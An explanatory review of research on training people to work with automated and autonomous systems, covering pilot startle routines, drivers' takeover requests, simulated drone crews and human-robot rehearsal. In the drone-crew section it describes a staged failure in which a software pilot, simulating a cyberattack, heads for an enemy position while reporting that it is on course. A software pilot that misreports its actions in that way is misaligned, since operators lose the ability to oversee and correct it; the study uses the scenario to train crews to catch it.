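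The pilots liked the course, and 39 of the 44 said they would or probably would use the technique in future. Two months later, 18 answered a follow-up questionnaire. Nine had experienced a startling or surprising event since the course, but only one of the nine had used the technique to control his emotions. The others couldn't say why they hadn't. Seven respondents had used it in other circumstances and found it calming.

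That sample is small, but the gap between intention and use is large and appears elsewhere too. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2019), in *Pilot Evaluations of a Non-Verbal Startle and Surprise Management Method*, taught a routine to 38 airline pilots by recorded video. Seven of them applied it in the simulator session that followed. In the COOL experiment, by contrast, about nine in ten pilots carried out the full routine, but they had practised it minutes earlier, had it written on a note in front of them, and knew the researchers were studying it.

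*Evaluation of Fixed-Wing Pilot Strategies in Startle and Surprise Events*, a survey of 92 commercial, military and private pilots, found that 95 per cent had been startled or surprised in flight, so occasions to use a routine are not rare. But the person has to remember the routine when stress makes remembering hard. *Recovery from startle and surprise*, a survey of 239 airline pilots about a routine called the Reset Method, found that one reason pilots did not apply it was an urge to act quickly, which the method is meant to restrain. Some pilots also found it hard to fit into emergencies that leave little time, such as upsets and emergency landings.

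Halldale's *First Look*, a trade-press report on the Reset Method's use in airline operations, says that 98.8 per cent of pilots who had used the method called it useful and none reported negative effects. This is encouraging, but pilots may not notice the most worrying effect, a worse first response. The COOL pilots typically rated their routine four out of five for usefulness while their first responses were getting worse.

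### What newer pilot studies add

Research since 2025 has looked more closely at which unexpected events do the most harm. Peng, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity on pilot trainees*, compared urgent events with minor ones. Twenty-seven trainees flew a simulated single-engine aircraft they knew well, with an instrument failure in one flight and a stall in the other. They strayed further from their assigned speed, height and heading in the flight with the stall. In a less familiar twin-engine simulator, 25 trainees had a much larger drop in accuracy after an engine failure, along with faster heartbeats and more anxiety, while minor events did little harm.

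Peng and colleagues conclude that familiarity reduces the effect of urgent events, and they recommend training across different aircraft. This is plausible, but the two experiments used different people and different emergencies, so the aircraft may not explain the difference in results. A stall also makes an aircraft deviate from its intended speed and height whoever is flying, so accuracy is a doubtful measure of how well a trainee coped.

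In the 2026 experiment by Chen and colleagues, startle slowed pilots' answers to spoken numbers. The slowing passed quickly after a lightning strike or a blank display, but it lasted throughout the half-minute of measurement when the event forced the pilots to struggle with the controls, as after an engine failure. Much of the mental impairment in an emergency may therefore come from the work of handling the machine, and only part from the shock.

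More experienced pilots also slowed down less, with a fairly strong correlation of about −0.6. This would fit the idea that practised handling leaves more attention free for thinking. But the correlation with age was almost the same, and the researchers could not assign experience to pilots. Neither this study nor the one by Peng and colleagues tested a training course. Their results suggest that operators should practise taking manual control until it needs little thought, because a navigator who struggles to steer the drone can't also work out why it left its route.

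### Practising with a machine that makes mistakes

In the experiments with pilots, the unexpected events were aircraft failures or weather. People who work with autonomous systems also have to deal with a machine that may give them wrong advice while appearing to work normally. Several experiments have tested whether letting people experience this prepares them better than telling them about it in a briefing.

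Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008). Twenty-four people learned to run a simulated life-support system with the help of software that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. All knew the software could be wrong, but only half saw it make errors during training. Later, the researchers measured how much of the available information each person looked up before accepting a diagnosis, which is a better indicator of trust in practice than a questionnaire.

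People who had experienced the errors checked more, although still not as much as they should have. When the software eventually gave a false diagnosis, those who followed it tended to have checked very little, but some people who had checked too little still avoided the mistake. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that exposure to errors changes how people check than that it prevents wrong actions. With only twelve people in each group, it was unlikely to show both.

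The kind of error people experience in training also matters. Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell showed this in *Experience of Automation Failures in Training* (2016), with 45 people and a similar simulated plant. One group trained with automation that never failed, another with automation that noticed faults but sometimes misdiagnosed them, and a third with automation that sometimes missed faults. A week later, everyone faced both kinds of error in a three-hour test.

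People who had trained with missed faults were very likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. They had presumably learned that the automation sometimes misses faults but that its diagnoses can be trusted when it gives them. Across the groups, people made many more errors when the automation misdiagnosed a fault than when it missed one. The groups trusted the automation to different degrees after training, but these differences disappeared during the test, so any caution learned in training faded with a little more experience.

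This is the same pattern as with the twin-engine aircraft. Practice improves how people handle the kind of failure they practised, but it carries over to other kinds weakly or not at all. With machine errors, it can even do harm if people assume that the failures they have seen are the only ones possible. If the flood crew's instructors stage only missing messages, the navigator may learn to worry when messages are missing and to believe every height reading that arrives. The instructors would do better to mix missing messages with false ones and let the navigator work out which she is dealing with. Researchers have tried related methods on whole teams, disrupting their normal coordination or teaching them how far to trust a machine.

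### Training drivers to take over

Drivers of automated cars are the largest group of people who may have to take over from a machine at short notice, and most get no training beyond the owner's manual. Researchers call the car's prompt to resume control a takeover request.

Hergeth, Lorenz and Krems studied how to prepare drivers for takeover requests in *Prior Familiarization With Takeover Requests Affects Drivers' Takeover Performance and Automation Trust* (2017). Before driving a simulated automated car, some people read a description of a request, some experienced one, some did both, and some did neither. Each then had to take over twice. Preparation helped more the first time than the second, because by then even the unprepared drivers had experienced a request. The unprepared drivers trusted the automation most, before and after the drive.

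This gain is worthwhile and takes little effort. A driver's first takeover on a real road may be dangerous, and with a single rehearsal the driver can make the clumsiest attempt in a simulator or an empty car park instead. But the training covers an event that the car detects and announces. The driver has to respond to a signal but doesn't have to recognise that anything is wrong, so the training is more like the predictable airline drill than the surprise that follows the drill.

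Drivers need more preparation when they have to notice the car's limits themselves. Boelhouwer, van den Beukel and colleagues, in *Should I take over?* (2019), gave some drivers detailed information about what a partially automated car could and could not handle. In the simulator, this was not enough to help them decide correctly when to rely on the car and when to take over. Reading about limits is weaker training than experiencing them, and varied practice might have worked better. It would have to include situations in which the car gives no warning of trouble ahead. It would also need some that look dangerous but that the car can handle, or drivers may learn to take over every time.

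## Does training the whole team help it recover from failures?

A team whose members are all good at their own jobs can still fail, because the person who has a piece of information may not know that someone else needs it. Suppose the photographer's screen stops showing the drone's height and speed. The navigator can still see both figures but has never had to pass them on, and can't tell that the photographer has lost them. The photographer may not realise that the navigator has them. To recover, the photographer has to ask for the figures, or the navigator has to volunteer them, before the drone passes the bridge.

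Courses for individual operators do little to help a team recover from failures, because each person learns one screen and one set of procedures. To improve recovery, trainers have to change how team members exchange information.

### A drone crew in a simulator

Much of the evidence comes from a simulated drone ground station that researchers at Arizona State University use. Each crew has a navigator, a photographer and a pilot, the same roles as in the flood crew, and each member sees different information. In more recent experiments, they communicate only by text chat.

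*The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021) describes the cycle of information, negotiation and feedback that every photograph requires. The navigator tells the pilot where the next target is and what limits on height and speed apply there. The photographer and the pilot then negotiate a height and speed that suit the camera settings and stay within those limits. Once the drone is in range, the photographer takes the picture, checks it, and tells the others whether they can move on, so the whole crew waits if the photographer forgets to report.

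The pilot is a person in some experiments and real software in others. Johnson and colleagues used a compromise called the Wizard of Oz method. They told participants the pilot was a computer program, but a researcher in another room played the part from a script.

They also staged two kinds of failure. An automation failure is a fault in equipment or displays. In one, the photographer's flight data vanish; in another, the photographer's messages stop reaching the pilot; in a third, all the crew's screens go dark one after another. An autonomy failure is a wrong decision or a misunderstanding by the software pilot. The pilot may keep asking for information it already has, or fly at the wrong height and speed for the target. In the most severe case, a simulated cyberattack, the pilot heads for an enemy position while reporting that it is on course. The crew had a fixed time, usually seven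 minutes, to deal with each failure, and succeeded only if they also got a good photograph.

### Disrupting practice on purpose

*Training adaptive teams* (Gorman, Cooke and Amazeen, 2010) compared three ways of training all-human crews on an earlier version of this task. Twenty-six crews flew nine missions each, three of which tested how well they adapted to unfamiliar situations.

Some crews had procedural training, in which they learned a fixed way to coordinate and kept to it. Others had cross-training, in which they learned each other's roles. The rest had perturbation training, in which trainers disrupted the routine, for example with a breakdown in communications, so that the crew had to find another way to get the photograph.

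Crews with perturbation training did significantly better than the others in two of the three tests. In the third, the cross-trained crews had the highest average score. Procedural training produced the least adaptive crews. *Knowledge training versus process training* (Gorman, Cooke and colleagues, 2007), an earlier conference paper on the same comparison, gives some idea of where the differences arose. Perturbation training helped when the workload was high, and crews with rigid procedures fell behind in one of the later missions that tested how much they had retained.

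The researchers' explanation is that a crew needs to practice coordinating in as many different ways as the mission will demand. If the photographer has only ever got the drone's height from the pilot, losing that link can stop the work. A crew that has had to improvise several routes for the information can try another, even if nobody rehearsed this particular failure. Varied practice helped airline pilots in the twin-engine simulator in much the same way, except that here the trainers vary who has to talk to whom.

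Cross-training taught people significantly more about how their team worked, as its supporters expect, but that knowledge apparently helped less than having been forced to work around a breakdown. According to ASU News' *Article on training adaptive teams earns professors, postdoc national recognition*, Cooke found this somewhat surprising because cross-training is so common that many people assume it is the best way to make a team adaptable. The experiment doesn't support her broader claim that perturbation training allows teams to be highly adaptable in any situation, because the training did not produce the best result in one of the three tests, and all three took place in the simulator where the crews had practised.

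*Team coordination dynamics* (2010), by the same three researchers, similarly found that human crews with mixed membership adapted better than crews with a long history together. Long-standing crews may therefore settle into routines that are hard to change. But crews with more stable coordination also overcame more of the staged disruptions, so unpredictability alone does not help a crew. A crew probably does best with a dependable routine and some experience of departing from it.

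People also have to be willing to speak up. In *Team Error Management Training*, Gray (2019) trained 97 three-person teams with methods that treat mistakes as something to learn from. The teams adapted more efficiently, and their members felt safer taking risks with one another, such as admitting an error. For a photographer with a question that may sound stupid, feeling safe enough to ask it could matter as much as knowing whom to ask.

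### Training a crew to work with a software pilot

A software pilot makes coordination harder because people tend to copy its habits. Lematta (2019), in *Exploratory Team Cognition and Resilience in Human Agent Teaming*, describes an experiment by McNeese and colleagues that compared crews whose pilot was an experienced human, a novice human or software. The crews with the experienced pilot performed best, and the other two groups did about equally well. But in the crews with software, people tended to request information instead of volunteering it. The software didn't anticipate its teammates' needs, and the people seem to have stopped anticipating one another's needs too. Similarly, Chiou and Lee found that people shared fewer resources with an uncooperative software agent in a simulated hospital scheduling task.

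Psychologists call this kind of mutual adjustment entrainment. Johnson and colleagues reasoned that good habits might spread through a crew the same way bad ones do. They had also examined the three best and three worst crews from an earlier experiment with staged failures. To overcome automation failures, crews had to share information quickly between workstations. To overcome autonomy failures, they had to keep sending correct information until the pilot understood. The researchers thought this persistence required well-calibrated trust, so that people would notice the pilot's error without giving up on the pilot.

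They used this to develop two kinds of training, which they tested on 30 crews, each with two participants and the scripted pilot. Every crew had half an hour of slides and a 40-minute practice mission, then five real missions, with failures staged in all but the first.

Ten crews received coordination training. Their slides showed what information each teammate could see and encouraged participants to share it. During the practice mission, the pilot modelled good communication by waiting only 20 seconds before sending or requesting information, instead of the usual 60.

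Ten other crews had trust calibration training. They read on slides that the pilot was still in development and made mistakes, and that working with it took persistence. During practice the pilot was slow to respond, and a researcher told the participants to resend their message because the pilot might be malfunctioning. The last ten crews were a control group that learned only the basic task.

| Training | Predicted effect | Result |
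|---|---|---|
| Coordination | People volunteer more information | Yes, compared with both other groups |
| Coordination | Crews photograph targets faster | Yes compared with the control group, but not significantly compared with calibration |
| Coordination | Crews overcome more automation failures | No |
| Calibration | Trust survives the pilot's failures | Yes on a single question, no on a longer questionnaire |
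| Calibration | Crews overcome more autonomy failures | No |

The most useful effect was that crews with coordination training were more likely than control crews to overcome autonomy failures. If the training had made no difference, a gap that large would turn up in only about 2 per cent of such experiments. A likely reason is that these crews had got used to sending information early and often, which is most of what it takes to correct a pilot's misunderstanding. The result still needs repeating, because nobody had predicted it and it rests on three autonomy failures per crew, or thirty attempts in each group. The paper also compares each kind of training only with the control group on this measure, so it doesn't show that coordination training works better than calibration training.

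The three groups performed almost the same on automation failures. Johnson and colleagues suggest that these failures required flexibility, whereas the training had only made the normal cycle faster. When the photographer can no longer send messages to the pilot, the crew has to pass them through the navigator, and a faster normal cycle doesn't help. In perturbation training, teams practise this kind of rerouting. The researchers left it out because they wanted to test training that works mainly through the machine's behaviour, but it is the obvious candidate for automation failures.

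The other gains from coordination training are less certain. Observers measured how much participants volunteered information by dividing the number of messages that gave information by the number that requested it. The ratio was higher in the coordination group and stayed higher after the pilot returned to its normal script, so the habit outlasted the practice mission. The researchers credit the pilot's example. But the slides had also told these participants to share information, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the example from that of the instruction. If the instruction raised the ratio, improving the slides would take less effort than reprogramming the pilot.

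The analysis of how fast crews took photographs seems to have treated several hundred targets as separate observations, although there were only 30 crews. That can make the difference in speed look more certain than it is.

### Steady trust is not the same as calibrated trust

After the last mission, crews with calibration training agreed more strongly than the other two groups with the statement "I trusted the pilot". Their answers had hardly changed since the first mission, even though the pilot had failed several times. The warning had apparently prepared them for the failures, so each one reduced their trust less.

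It's unclear whether this was the right amount of trust, because the researchers didn't compare people's ratings with a measure of the pilot's reliability. All three groups faced the same scheduled failures but ended with different levels of trust, so at least one group must have trusted the pilot too much or too little. The group with the highest trust may simply have been the most forgiving. The training was also supposed to lower people's expectations at the start, but the paper reports a difference between the groups only at the end. A longer questionnaire about the pilot's ability, integrity and goodwill found no significant differences.

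The trust ratings did not predict performance well. Crews with coordination training trusted the pilot less at the end than crews with calibration training did, but they were the ones who handled its failures better than the control group.

The simulator was a weak test of calibration training, as Johnson and colleagues recognise. Only the pilot could steer the drone. If the drone malfunctioned, people could keep talking to it or give up, and neither choice depends much on judging its reliability precisely. On a real mission, the navigator can often take control or abandon a target, so trusting the machine too much or too little matters a great deal. It is reasonable to conclude that warnings about a machine's faults don't teach a crew how to work around them, but it is still unclear whether the warnings help people decide when to override the machine.

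### How crews find new ways to talk

Lematta looked more closely at the flexibility that coordination training failed to provide. He analysed 19 crews that flew ten missions in two sessions one to two weeks apart, again with a researcher following a script as the pilot. He counted every chat message that was new for that crew in its content, sender or recipient, leaving out routine messages about targets. For example, a message would count as new if the navigator copied the photographer in on details normally meant only for the pilot.

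The best crews averaged about 46 such messages per mission, the middling crews about 22 and the worst crews about 36. The worst crews did not differ significantly from the best, so these counts don't show that experimenting makes a crew better. Lematta suggests that the worst crews may have experimented at bad moments or sent things that nobody needed. A crew that tries something new while the drone is over the target, rather than between targets, can miss pictures.

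The difference between the best and middling crews is rather weak. It counts as significant only because the thesis used a looser threshold than usual to make up for the small sample. The direction of cause is also unclear, since Lematta sorted the crews by how well they had performed and then compared their messages. Crews that were coping well may have had more time to chat.

The change over time is more informative. New kinds of message were common in the first four missions, when most of the failures were new. They became rarer from the fifth to the ninth, when familiar failures returned, possibly because the crews had settled into a routine. In the tenth mission, when the cyberattack first happened, the average jumped from about 32 to 45, roughly the level of the first mission. The crews could still experiment when their routine stopped working. However, the tenth mission also had three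 failures instead of two, which might account for some of the jump.

The instructions that made the software pilot easier to work with may have discouraged this. Each participant had a reference sheet that said to write in simple sentences, put everything about a target into one message, and avoid sending teammates unnecessary information. These rules made sense because if the photographer's request for more height arrived in the middle of the navigator's instructions, the pilot might apply it to the wrong target. But when a display fails, the crew depends on messages that would normally be unnecessary. Trainers who teach people to write for a machine should probably also teach them when to break those rules.

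### How far the results carry

Participants in the 2021 experiment were aged 18 to 33, came from the university and the surrounding area, and had a little over an hour of training. Professional crews would know their equipment better and might already know who else can see a missing figure. They would also have stronger habits, which might make a 40-minute lesson less effective. The size of the effects among novices is therefore a poor guide to how much an experienced crew would gain.

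From the second mission onwards, there were two failures every 40 minutes, so by the end the crews must have expected trouble and wondered only what kind it would be. A real crew may fly for months without a serious failure, and when one begins, part of the difficulty is noticing it. The researchers had also worked out a solution to every staged failure in advance. The crews trained and flew all their missions within about seven hours, so it is not known whether their new habits would have lasted a month.

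The scripted pilot is a smaller problem than it may seem. In an experiment by Demir and Cooke that Lematta describes, people who believed that their human teammate was software made more suggestions and reported less workload than those who knew the teammate was human. The belief alone changes how people behave, so the deception captures something about working with a machine. A script also lets researchers produce the same misunderstanding at the same point for every crew, which would be hard to do with real software. But a script can't reproduce failures that nobody thought to write into it.

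The script is also dated because it imitated software with limited English, and much of the crews' work was coping with that. A pilot built on a modern language model would understand most ordinary phrasing, so crews would probably spend less time repeating themselves. But it might also misread an order and confirm it fluently, and persistence wouldn't help if nobody noticed the error. The cyberattack was the most similar failure, because the pilot's reports sounded normal while the drone flew the wrong way. People had to compare the pilot's reports with the drone's actual course to catch it. Training for a more fluent teammate should probably include a lot of this checking. *Different Methods of Team Adaptation in Response to Uncertainty* (2025) examines a related problem, how three-person drone crews cope when a teammate causes the disruption.

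### What trainers put on their lists

*Considerations for Adapting Training Technologies for Manned-Unmanned Teaming Operations* (Anania, Atkinson and colleagues, 2020), written for the US Navy, lists nine kinds of knowledge, skill and attitude that people need in such teams, grouped under communication, trust and workload balance. They include understanding how the system works and how the team coordinates, troubleshooting, recognising abnormal patterns, and calibrated trust. Atkinson and Pharmer, who both worked on the list, later used the same headings in work with others on training pilots who will fly alongside autonomous aircraft.

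Rebensky, Nguyen and colleagues at Florida Tech and the Air Force Research Laboratory argue in *There's no "I" in HAT* that what people need depends on how much responsibility the machine has. In any human-autonomy team, people should know what the machine can do, know everyone's role and feel confident about managing the machine. As the machine takes on more responsibility, they also need adaptability, calibrated trust and the ability to see a situation from another's perspective. The paper adds that open-minded people who tolerate ambiguity may cope better when an update changes the machine without warning, though this is more relevant to recruitment than to training.

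The evidence behind both lists is mostly indirect. Rebensky and colleagues took their teamwork skills largely from research on all-human teams. Anania and colleagues relied on published research and on the human factors behind past mishaps. These sources are a reasonable basis for deciding what to study, but they don't show that training any item on either list helps a team recover from a failure. In *Situation Awareness Training as a Prerequisite for Handling Complexity in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Stensrud, Simonsen and colleagues (2024) propose an experiment on one skill of this kind, keeping track of the situation.

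The existing experiments match the lists only loosely. Both lists include calibrated trust, but in the one direct test at Arizona State, training for it did not improve recovery. There is better evidence for volunteering information early and, in human crews, for practising how to work around a broken link. The lists cover these skills only under broad names such as "team coordination" and "adaptability", which give an instructor little to work with. An instructor could do more with a specific drill, such as one in which the photographer's display goes blank and the crew passes only if the navigator starts reading out the height and speed.

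## What does rehearsing missions with the machine add?

The drone crews in Arizona trained with a scripted stand-in for a software pilot. In a joint rehearsal, people practise with the machine they will use, on the kind of mission they will fly or drive, and the machine can adjust to them if it was built to learn. A course might teach the flood crew's navigator that drones turn back when their batteries run low, while a rehearsal along the river would show her that this drone, with its current software, turns back at 45 per cent charge when it faces a headwind on the way home.

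Rehearsal can help a team form expectations, decide who does what, and find faults before the mission. It may do one of these well and another badly, so it helps to consider each one separately.

The Defense Science Board proposed rehearsal as a way to form expectations "based on current capabilities". Those expectations are reliable only while the capabilities stay the same.

Deciding who does what depends partly on goals. The Board noted that in many of the airline accidents of the 1990s that involved automation, the crew and the flight computer had different goals. The crew might be trying to stay on the approach path while the computer was abandoning the landing. The flood crew could have a less obvious version of this problem. If smoke covers a bridge, the software pilot may circle until it receives an order, while the navigator assumes that it will move on by itself. A rehearsal with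 smoke would reveal that nobody is responsible for abandoning a target.

Exposing faults is useful even if nobody's expectations change, because engineers can then repair the machine. Testers look for faults too, but operators often use a machine in ways that the testers didn't try.

### Swapping roles with a robot

Nikolaidis and Shah (2013), in *Human-Robot Cross-Training*, adapted cross-training for a person and a robot. Each of their 36 participants placed screws in three positions, and an industrial robot drilled them. Some people like to place all the screws first, while others want the robot to drill each one immediately. The researchers asked each participant which they preferred, then deliberately started the robot with a different plan.

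Half of the experiment took place in a virtual workshop, where one group of participants repeatedly swapped roles with the robot. In the normal roles, the robot recorded what the person did in each situation and updated its estimate of what the person would do next. After the swap, the person did the drilling, and each time they chose a drilling action, the robot added a fixed amount to the value it gave that action in that situation. It then recalculated its plan to earn the highest total value, given its updated estimate of what the person would do. The other group never swapped roles and instead rated each of the robot's actions as good, neutral or bad, which is a standard way to teach a robot.

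Afterwards, the researchers asked everyone which drilling actions they wanted from the robot. In the group that had swapped roles, the robot's plan matched 96 per cent of those actions on average, compared with 75 per cent in the other group. People who had swapped roles also trusted the robot more.

Everyone then did the task with the real robot. For this part, the researchers compared only the 20 people who preferred to place the next screw while the robot drilled the last one, since other preferences involve more waiting. Those who had swapped roles spent an average of 5.4 seconds moving at the same time as the robot, compared with 3.2 seconds for the rating group, and waited 7.2 seconds for it, compared with 10.2. Nikolaidis and Shah describe the shorter wait as a 41 per cent reduction, but these averages give a 29 per cent reduction; the rating group waited 41 per cent longer. Some people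 in the rating group waited because they weren't sure what the robot would do next, and some stood back while it moved.

This is good evidence that swapping roles works better than rating the robot, but it doesn't show that rehearsal works better than no rehearsal, because both groups practised. The robot also used a different learning method in each group, so part of the gain may come from the software.

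People's expectations came true largely because the robot changed to fit them. It began with a plan that the person disliked and ended with one that the person had more or less dictated, and 28 of the 36 people kept the same preference throughout. Such changes are fine for screws, where any order will do, but the flood crew wouldn't want the software pilot to adopt the navigator's preferences about battery reserves. When the machine has a good reason for its behaviour, the person has to adjust, and this experiment provides little evidence of how well rehearsal gets people to do so.

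Nothing unexpected happened during the task either. The closest measure to surprise was the robot's uncertainty about the person's next action. This uncertainty fell more when people swapped roles, and among those people it differed significantly between those who kept their preference and those who changed their minds. Nikolaidis, Lasota and colleagues (2015), in *Improved human–robot team performance through cross-training*, suggest that such a measure could help a machine detect human errors. A software pilot that has rehearsed with the navigator could predict her normal orders to some extent, and might query one that was very unusual for her.

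### Practising under changing conditions

Swapping roles becomes impractical when the jobs are very different or the team is large. Ramakrishnan, Zhang and Shah (2017), in *Perturbation Training for Human-Robot Teams*, instead tried perturbation training, which had helped all-human teams adapt.

Each team of one person and one robot had to put out fires in a row of five houses. At every step, the two agreed which fire each would fight. One of them either proposed an action for both or announced only its own, and the person had ten seconds to reply or decide. Wind made the fires spread and dryness made houses burn down faster, so a plan that worked on a calm day could fail on a windy one.

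Thirty-six teams did this in simulation, in three groups. Every team had six practice rounds:

- One group practised two rounds in calm conditions, two in wind and two in dry conditions. Its robot kept a separate strategy for each condition and could draw on all of them when it met a new one.
- Another group had the same varied practice, but its robot kept a single strategy and revised it each time.
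- The last group practised six times in calm conditions, also with a robot that kept a single strategy.

The test had three rounds. One was calm, but its fires differed in strength from those in practice. The other two combined wind and dryness, which no team had practised together. In the very dry round with a little wind, the teams with varied practice and a library of strategies did significantly better than the teams that had practised only in calm conditions. In the very windy round with a little dryness, they did better on average, but the difference could have been due to chance. They did no worse in the calm round, although they had practised less in calm conditions.

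Among the teams with varied practice, those whose robot kept a library of strategies did significantly better in two of the three rounds than those whose robot kept only one. Ramakrishnan and colleagues conclude that people can't make up for a robot that learns badly. For the flood crew, varied rehearsal could therefore be partly wasted if the software pilot overwrites what it learned in wind as soon as it practises in smoke.

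It is harder to tell how much varied practice helped by itself. The teams that did best had both varied practice and better software, whereas the teams they beat in the dry round had neither. A fairer comparison would be between the two groups whose robots had the same simple software, but the researchers didn't test that difference for significance. The conditions were also less surprising because, at least during practice, people and robots received rough figures for wind and dryness, so nobody had to work out that something had changed.

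Twelve more teams practised in simulation and then did the test with a physical robot, which took spoken orders and pressed buttons to put out lights that stood for fires. They scored slightly better than the teams that stayed in simulation, but the difference was not significant. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to rehearse cheaply on a computer, but it applies more to shared decisions than to the machinery, because a researcher corrected the robot's speech-recognition errors by hand. A real crew would have to cope with those errors, and simulated rehearsal would not have prepared them for that.

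The researchers also used simulated people to test who should lead. When the simulated partner chose actions at random, the team did as well or better in eight of ten tasks if the robot dominated the decisions. When the partner chose sensibly, who dominated made little difference. So the right division of labour depends on how good each side is at the task, and a rehearsal is a reasonable way to find that out.

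Teams with a machine may need more rehearsal than teams of people. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) describes an experiment in which some teams believed one of their members was an AI, although an expert human was secretly in control. These teams did worse than all-human teams on harder tasks and gained less from repeated practice. The belief alone seems to have reduced what people learned from working together.

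### Watching the robots work alone

These experiments used small, well-defined tasks. The best evidence from a realistic mission comes from *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022). The robots in this study searched for mannequins, which stood in for survivors, and for objects such as ropes and drills. The search followed the format of a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which robot teams explored tunnels and caves.

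The researchers began with recordings of four hour-long cave searches. The operators had steered the robots by hand less than 4 per cent of the time, so it was unclear how much they contributed. The researchers then ran twelve half-hour missions on an outdoor course in Brisbane that they rearranged each day. The two operators had each done about 100 earlier runs. In half of the missions, the operator could redirect or drive the robots, while in the rest he could only watch and confirm the objects they reported.

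With an operator in control, the teams found 90 of 96 objects. Robinson and colleagues report that the robots alone found 81. The lists for each mission add up to 79, apparently because two finds came after time had run out. The operator-led teams also covered about 11 per cent more ground. But operators had to work harder in these missions and took longer to look at what the robots had found, averaging 103 seconds rather than 68.

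Most of the difference in the number of objects found came from one pair of missions. The researchers had added an obstacle that left only a narrow gap, and the robots on their own made little progress beyond it. They found seven objects, while the operator-led team found 14 on the same course. In three of the other five pairs, the two kinds of team found the same number of objects within the time limit. The operator therefore helped little in ordinary conditions and a lot when the robots had trouble with the course, as one would expect if the main reason to have a person there is to handle the unexpected.

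Watching the robots changed how the operators wanted to work with them. Both said in interviews that the robots were more capable than they had thought. One said he had learned to let the robots work and step in only when one was doing something harmful. He recommended showing new operators an autonomous run early on, because people are tempted to take over from a machine they don't trust. On an earlier cave run, operators who lacked confidence in the software had taken control and rolled the robots over, damaging them.

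This result is useful for joint rehearsal because an operator who always intervenes never finds out what the machine would have done. If the navigator takes over each time the drone slows down near a bridge, she may never learn that it would have got past without her. A rehearsal should include some runs in which she may not intervene, as long as someone else can stop the drone in an emergency.

But the evidence for the change is two experts' predictions about their own behaviour. A count of how often they intervened in later missions would be much stronger evidence. The operator-led mission also came first in every session, so the operators judged the robots on a course they had just explored themselves. An operator new to the course might have found the robots' choices more alarming or missed the robots' mistakes.

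It is also unclear whether intervening less was the right lesson. The operator who watched the robots get stuck said that the narrow gaps needed a person's input, although he too said later that he might rely on the software more. The other operator expected any harmful behaviour to be obvious, but in the interview after the same mission he said he couldn't tell that a robot had a motor fault until he checked on it and saw that it hadn't moved. An operator who intervenes less because the robots usually work without help will take longer to notice such a fault. A crew that rehearses only on easy courses could learn to trust the machine too much.

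The missions were useful for finding faults. One robot got through a narrow gap and then stopped because its software generated no further task. Another wandered into an area that should have been closed off. Outdoors, the software sometimes treated open ground as a huge unexplored region and wasted time there. The operators asked for better alerts about robots in trouble. None of these findings required the operators to change their expectations, and engineers could act on each one before a real search.

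### Rehearsal in the armed forces

Military rehearsal can mix real and simulated equipment. A pilot in the air, another in a simulator and computer-generated aircraft can all take part in the same mission. A unit can then practise with more machines than it owns, and lose some of them without much harm. The Defense Science Board recommended bringing people into live and simulated trials soon after the initial design, partly to work out tactics. It also wanted an independent group to play the enemy at every stage, for example by feeding the machine false sensor readings.

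The US Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit, at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, works out how uncrewed combat aircraft should fly beside crewed jets. The Army, in its Project Convergence exercises, and the Navy, through Task Force 59, have also tested people and uncrewed machines together in the field. Much of this work is about tactics and the division of labour, which is a sensible place to start because few people have flown beside these machines. A successful exercise shows that a team can carry out that mission. To show that rehearsal also improved the crew's expectations, someone would have to ask the pilots what the uncrewed aircraft was about to do and check whether their answers got better.

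A simulator also has to run the same software as the aircraft, or the crew will rehearse with a different teammate. It needs realistic sensor data as well, and it contains only the conditions that its programmers thought of. Simulators are therefore a good place to form expectations and settle roles, but live trials are more likely to reveal faults that nobody had imagined. (Live trials can also cause accidents.)

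Stensrud and colleagues at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment propose a more detailed plan, with three stages of practice for crews who control a swarm of surveillance drones. Operators first learn which tasks the swarm can do alone when the surroundings are simple or complicated, and stable or fast-changing. They then see how this changes as conditions change. For example, if civilians enter an area that had held only military vehicles, the swarm may need help with a task it was doing alone a minute earlier. Finally, the operators plan and run simulated missions in which they choose how closely to supervise the drones and get feedback on their choice.

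The plan is so far a proposal without results. Its last stage is the most promising part, because operators may learn from choosing wrongly. In some missions, conditions also get easier again so that operators practise handing tasks back to the drones as well as taking them over. Stensrud and colleagues want a new analysis of the system's capabilities for each new version. The swarm's reaction to a lost radio link or a low battery can also differ between missions, so a crew that has rehearsed one kind of mission may have wrong expectations about another.

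### When an update moves the errors

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) showed that an update can cause trouble even when it makes the machine better.

People hired online played a game in which they inspected objects on an assembly line. A program called Marvin labelled each object as defective or not, and was right 80 per cent of the time. The player could accept the label or have the object checked properly. Accepting a correct label earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one lost 16 cents, and a check earned nothing. A player who always accepted would break even on average, since four gains of 4 cents cancel one loss of 16. To make money, players had to learn when Marvin was wrong. If it failed on every blue square, for example, a player who noticed this could have the blue squares checked and accept the label for everything else.

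Halfway through the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85 per cent. For some players, Marvin now failed only on some of the objects it used to get wrong, such as small blue squares. These players did better than players who received no update. For others, Marvin now failed on objects it used to get right. Their teams did worse than teams that kept the old, less accurate Marvin, because the players went on trusting it on those objects until they had learned the new pattern.

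A version of this could easily happen to the flood crew. Suppose the software pilot has to judge whether the way past a bridge is clear of cables, and is right 90 per cent of the time. In 1,000 approaches it makes 100 errors, all of them when the sun is low. After many rehearsals, the navigator knows this. She checks the camera picture whenever the sun is low and leaves the drone alone otherwise. Then an update raises the software's accuracy to 94 per cent. It now makes only 60 errors, but half of them occur under cloud, where she has learned not to check. If she catches every error when she does check, the results look like this:

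| In 1,000 approaches | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Software errors in low sun, which she checks | 100 | 30 |
| Software errors under cloud, which she doesn't check | 0 | 30 |
| Errors that nobody catches | 0 | 30 |
| Accuracy of the software | 90% | 94% |
| Accuracy of the team | 100% | 97% |

The update improved the software by four percentage points but made the team three points worse, assuming the navigator catches every error she checks for. If she catches nine in ten, 10 errors get through before the update and 33 after it. The update makes the team worse if she was catching more than about 57 per cent of errors in low sun. Below that rate, the team does better with the new version, because the software's improvement outweighs the errors she no longer catches. The better a crew has learned the old machine's weaknesses, the more an update like this one worsens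 its performance.

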